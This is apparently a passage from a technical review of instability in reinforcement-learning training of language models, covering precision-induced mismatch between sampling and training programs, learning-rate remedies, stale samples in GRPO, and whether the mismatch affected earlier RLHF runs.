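With FP16, the differences between the algorithms almost vanished. FP16 also helped the 14-billion-weight dense model, the 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, and LoRA training, which collapsed after about 600 steps in BF16.

FP16 also makes the gradients more precise, so it might have helped for reasons unrelated to the mismatch. But when the team kept training in BF16 and used 32-bit numbers only for sampling, training became fully stable, though sampling took nearly three times as long. This suggests that more precise gradients were not the main reason FP16 helped. A smaller mismatch may also partly explain why Stiennon and colleagues got better results with 32-bit weights.

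Zhang, Li and colleagues think that precision is only part of the explanation. Their runs on mathematics collapsed at around step 300, as the mismatch grew sharply. Cutting the learning rate tenfold, from 0.000001 to 0.0000001, kept the mismatch small, although both programs rounded as before. They suspect that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where rounding errors have bigger effects. They also report that adjusting precision did not prevent a collapse in their own test.

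Their remedy is to lower the learning rate after a jump in the length of the answers, which in their runs rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. The worst-case error in the gradient grows with the square of the answer's length, as does the penalty in the DPPO team's first bound, so tripling the length allows nine times the error. They halve the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. With this change, models with four and eight billion weights trained stably and reached higher peaks.

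These results are compatible with VeXact's. Rounding starts the disagreement, and the size of the updates affects how quickly it grows, so removing the rounding error or making the updates smaller can prevent a collapse. The sensitivity to the learning rate that other teams see may partly be sensitivity to this disagreement.

### Stale samples

The programs can also disagree because they hold different weights. Some answers take minutes to write and others take hours, so large systems keep training while the slower answers finish. By the time an answer reaches the training program, the policy may have changed many times.

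Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, measured what this does to GRPO. In March 2026 they reported training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a sampling policy that lagged a fixed number of updates behind:

| Lag in updates | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stable |
| 8 | Collapse around step 220 |
| 16 | Collapse around step 150 |
| 32 | Collapse around step 130 |

Successive gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions when there was no lag, but with a lag they became strongly aligned before the reward fell, at around step 80 in the run with a lag of 16. A likely reason is that stale answers don't reflect the latest updates, so each batch can repeat a correction the policy has already made, causing it to overshoot.

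Xu and colleagues' method shrinks the part of each gradient that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the two are too similar. With this method, training remained stable at large lags. This result supports their explanation, though the method also makes the updates smaller, which could stabilize training by itself.

Training can stay stable despite a long lag between the sampled and the trained model. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, made 1,024 updates on each very large batch of answers. With the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, training was stable but levelled off early, because clipping discarded more and more tokens. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

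In May 2026 they found that that collapse began in answers with negative advantages, after training had made some token extremely unlikely, with a ratio below 0.0001. Blocking updates on those tokens didn't help, but blocking updates on the other tokens after them did.

Suppose the 50th token of a bad answer has a ratio of 0.0001, and all the others have a ratio of 1. The current policy would produce the first 50 tokens only one ten-thousandth as often as the old policy did. But GRPO weights the 51st token only by its own ratio, so that token still gets full weight. The policy therefore keeps learning from the rest of an answer that it would almost never write, and clipping each token separately doesn't prevent this.

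Tian and colleagues ignore an entire low-scoring answer if it contains such a token. With four rounds of sampling in 4,096 updates, their method matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by about a third on average.

Xu and colleagues saw a collapse at a lag of 8, while the other team made 1,024 updates on old samples without one. Drift in the sampling policy may explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues' sampling policy kept following the trained policy at a fixed distance, while the other team's stayed unchanged for 1,024 updates at a time, more like the fixed teacher in supervised fine-tuning. The two teams also used different models and settings, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

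Stale samples and rounding errors need different remedies. Marek and Ryabinin found that training with PPO's clipping remained stable when the sampler was updated only every 64 steps, but collapsed when the sampler used low-precision arithmetic. Clipping suits ratios that change as the policy is updated, whereas rounding errors make the ratios wrong from the start. Score centering alone worked best with a low-precision sampler, but combining it with importance sampling worked best with stale samples. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) also finds that score centering can perform worse as samples become staler.

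### Does the mismatch affect training on human feedback?

The VeXact results are strong evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse by itself, but they cover only mathematics problems and models with 1 to 30 billion weights. The team repeated the GRPO comparison with three random seeds, a second set of problems and a small Llama model, and VeXact was more stable each time. The 30-billion-weight comparison used only one seed.

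All these runs with identical probabilities used exact rewards. It is unknown whether matching the two programs would also make training against a reward model more stable. The argument about drift doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so there is no obvious reason why a learned reward would prevent drift. But removing the mismatch should not prevent over-optimisation, which DPPO did not prevent either.

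It is also unknown whether the mismatch contributed to the RLHF failures between 2019 and 2023. Huang and colleagues and Hugging Face pointed out in 2024 that dropout and 16-bit rounding, both in use during those years, can make a token's probability differ between sampling and training. But the early runs were short and produced short answers, which should have left less time for drift to build up. They also usually had a KL penalty, which should have held the policy closer to its starting point.

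The critic may also have helped. Marek and Ryabinin note that a perfect critic would cancel drift on average, because it subtracts the expected reward at every point in the answer rather than one average for the whole group. A real critic would do this only partly. Still, the same mismatch could do more damage without a critic, which may answer the objection that a mismatch can't explain why GRPO collapses on some search tasks where PPO stays stable. Repeating an early RLHF run with its original settings, once with an ordinary sampler and once with a sampler whose probabilities are identical to the trained model's, would show whether the mismatch mattered in that run.
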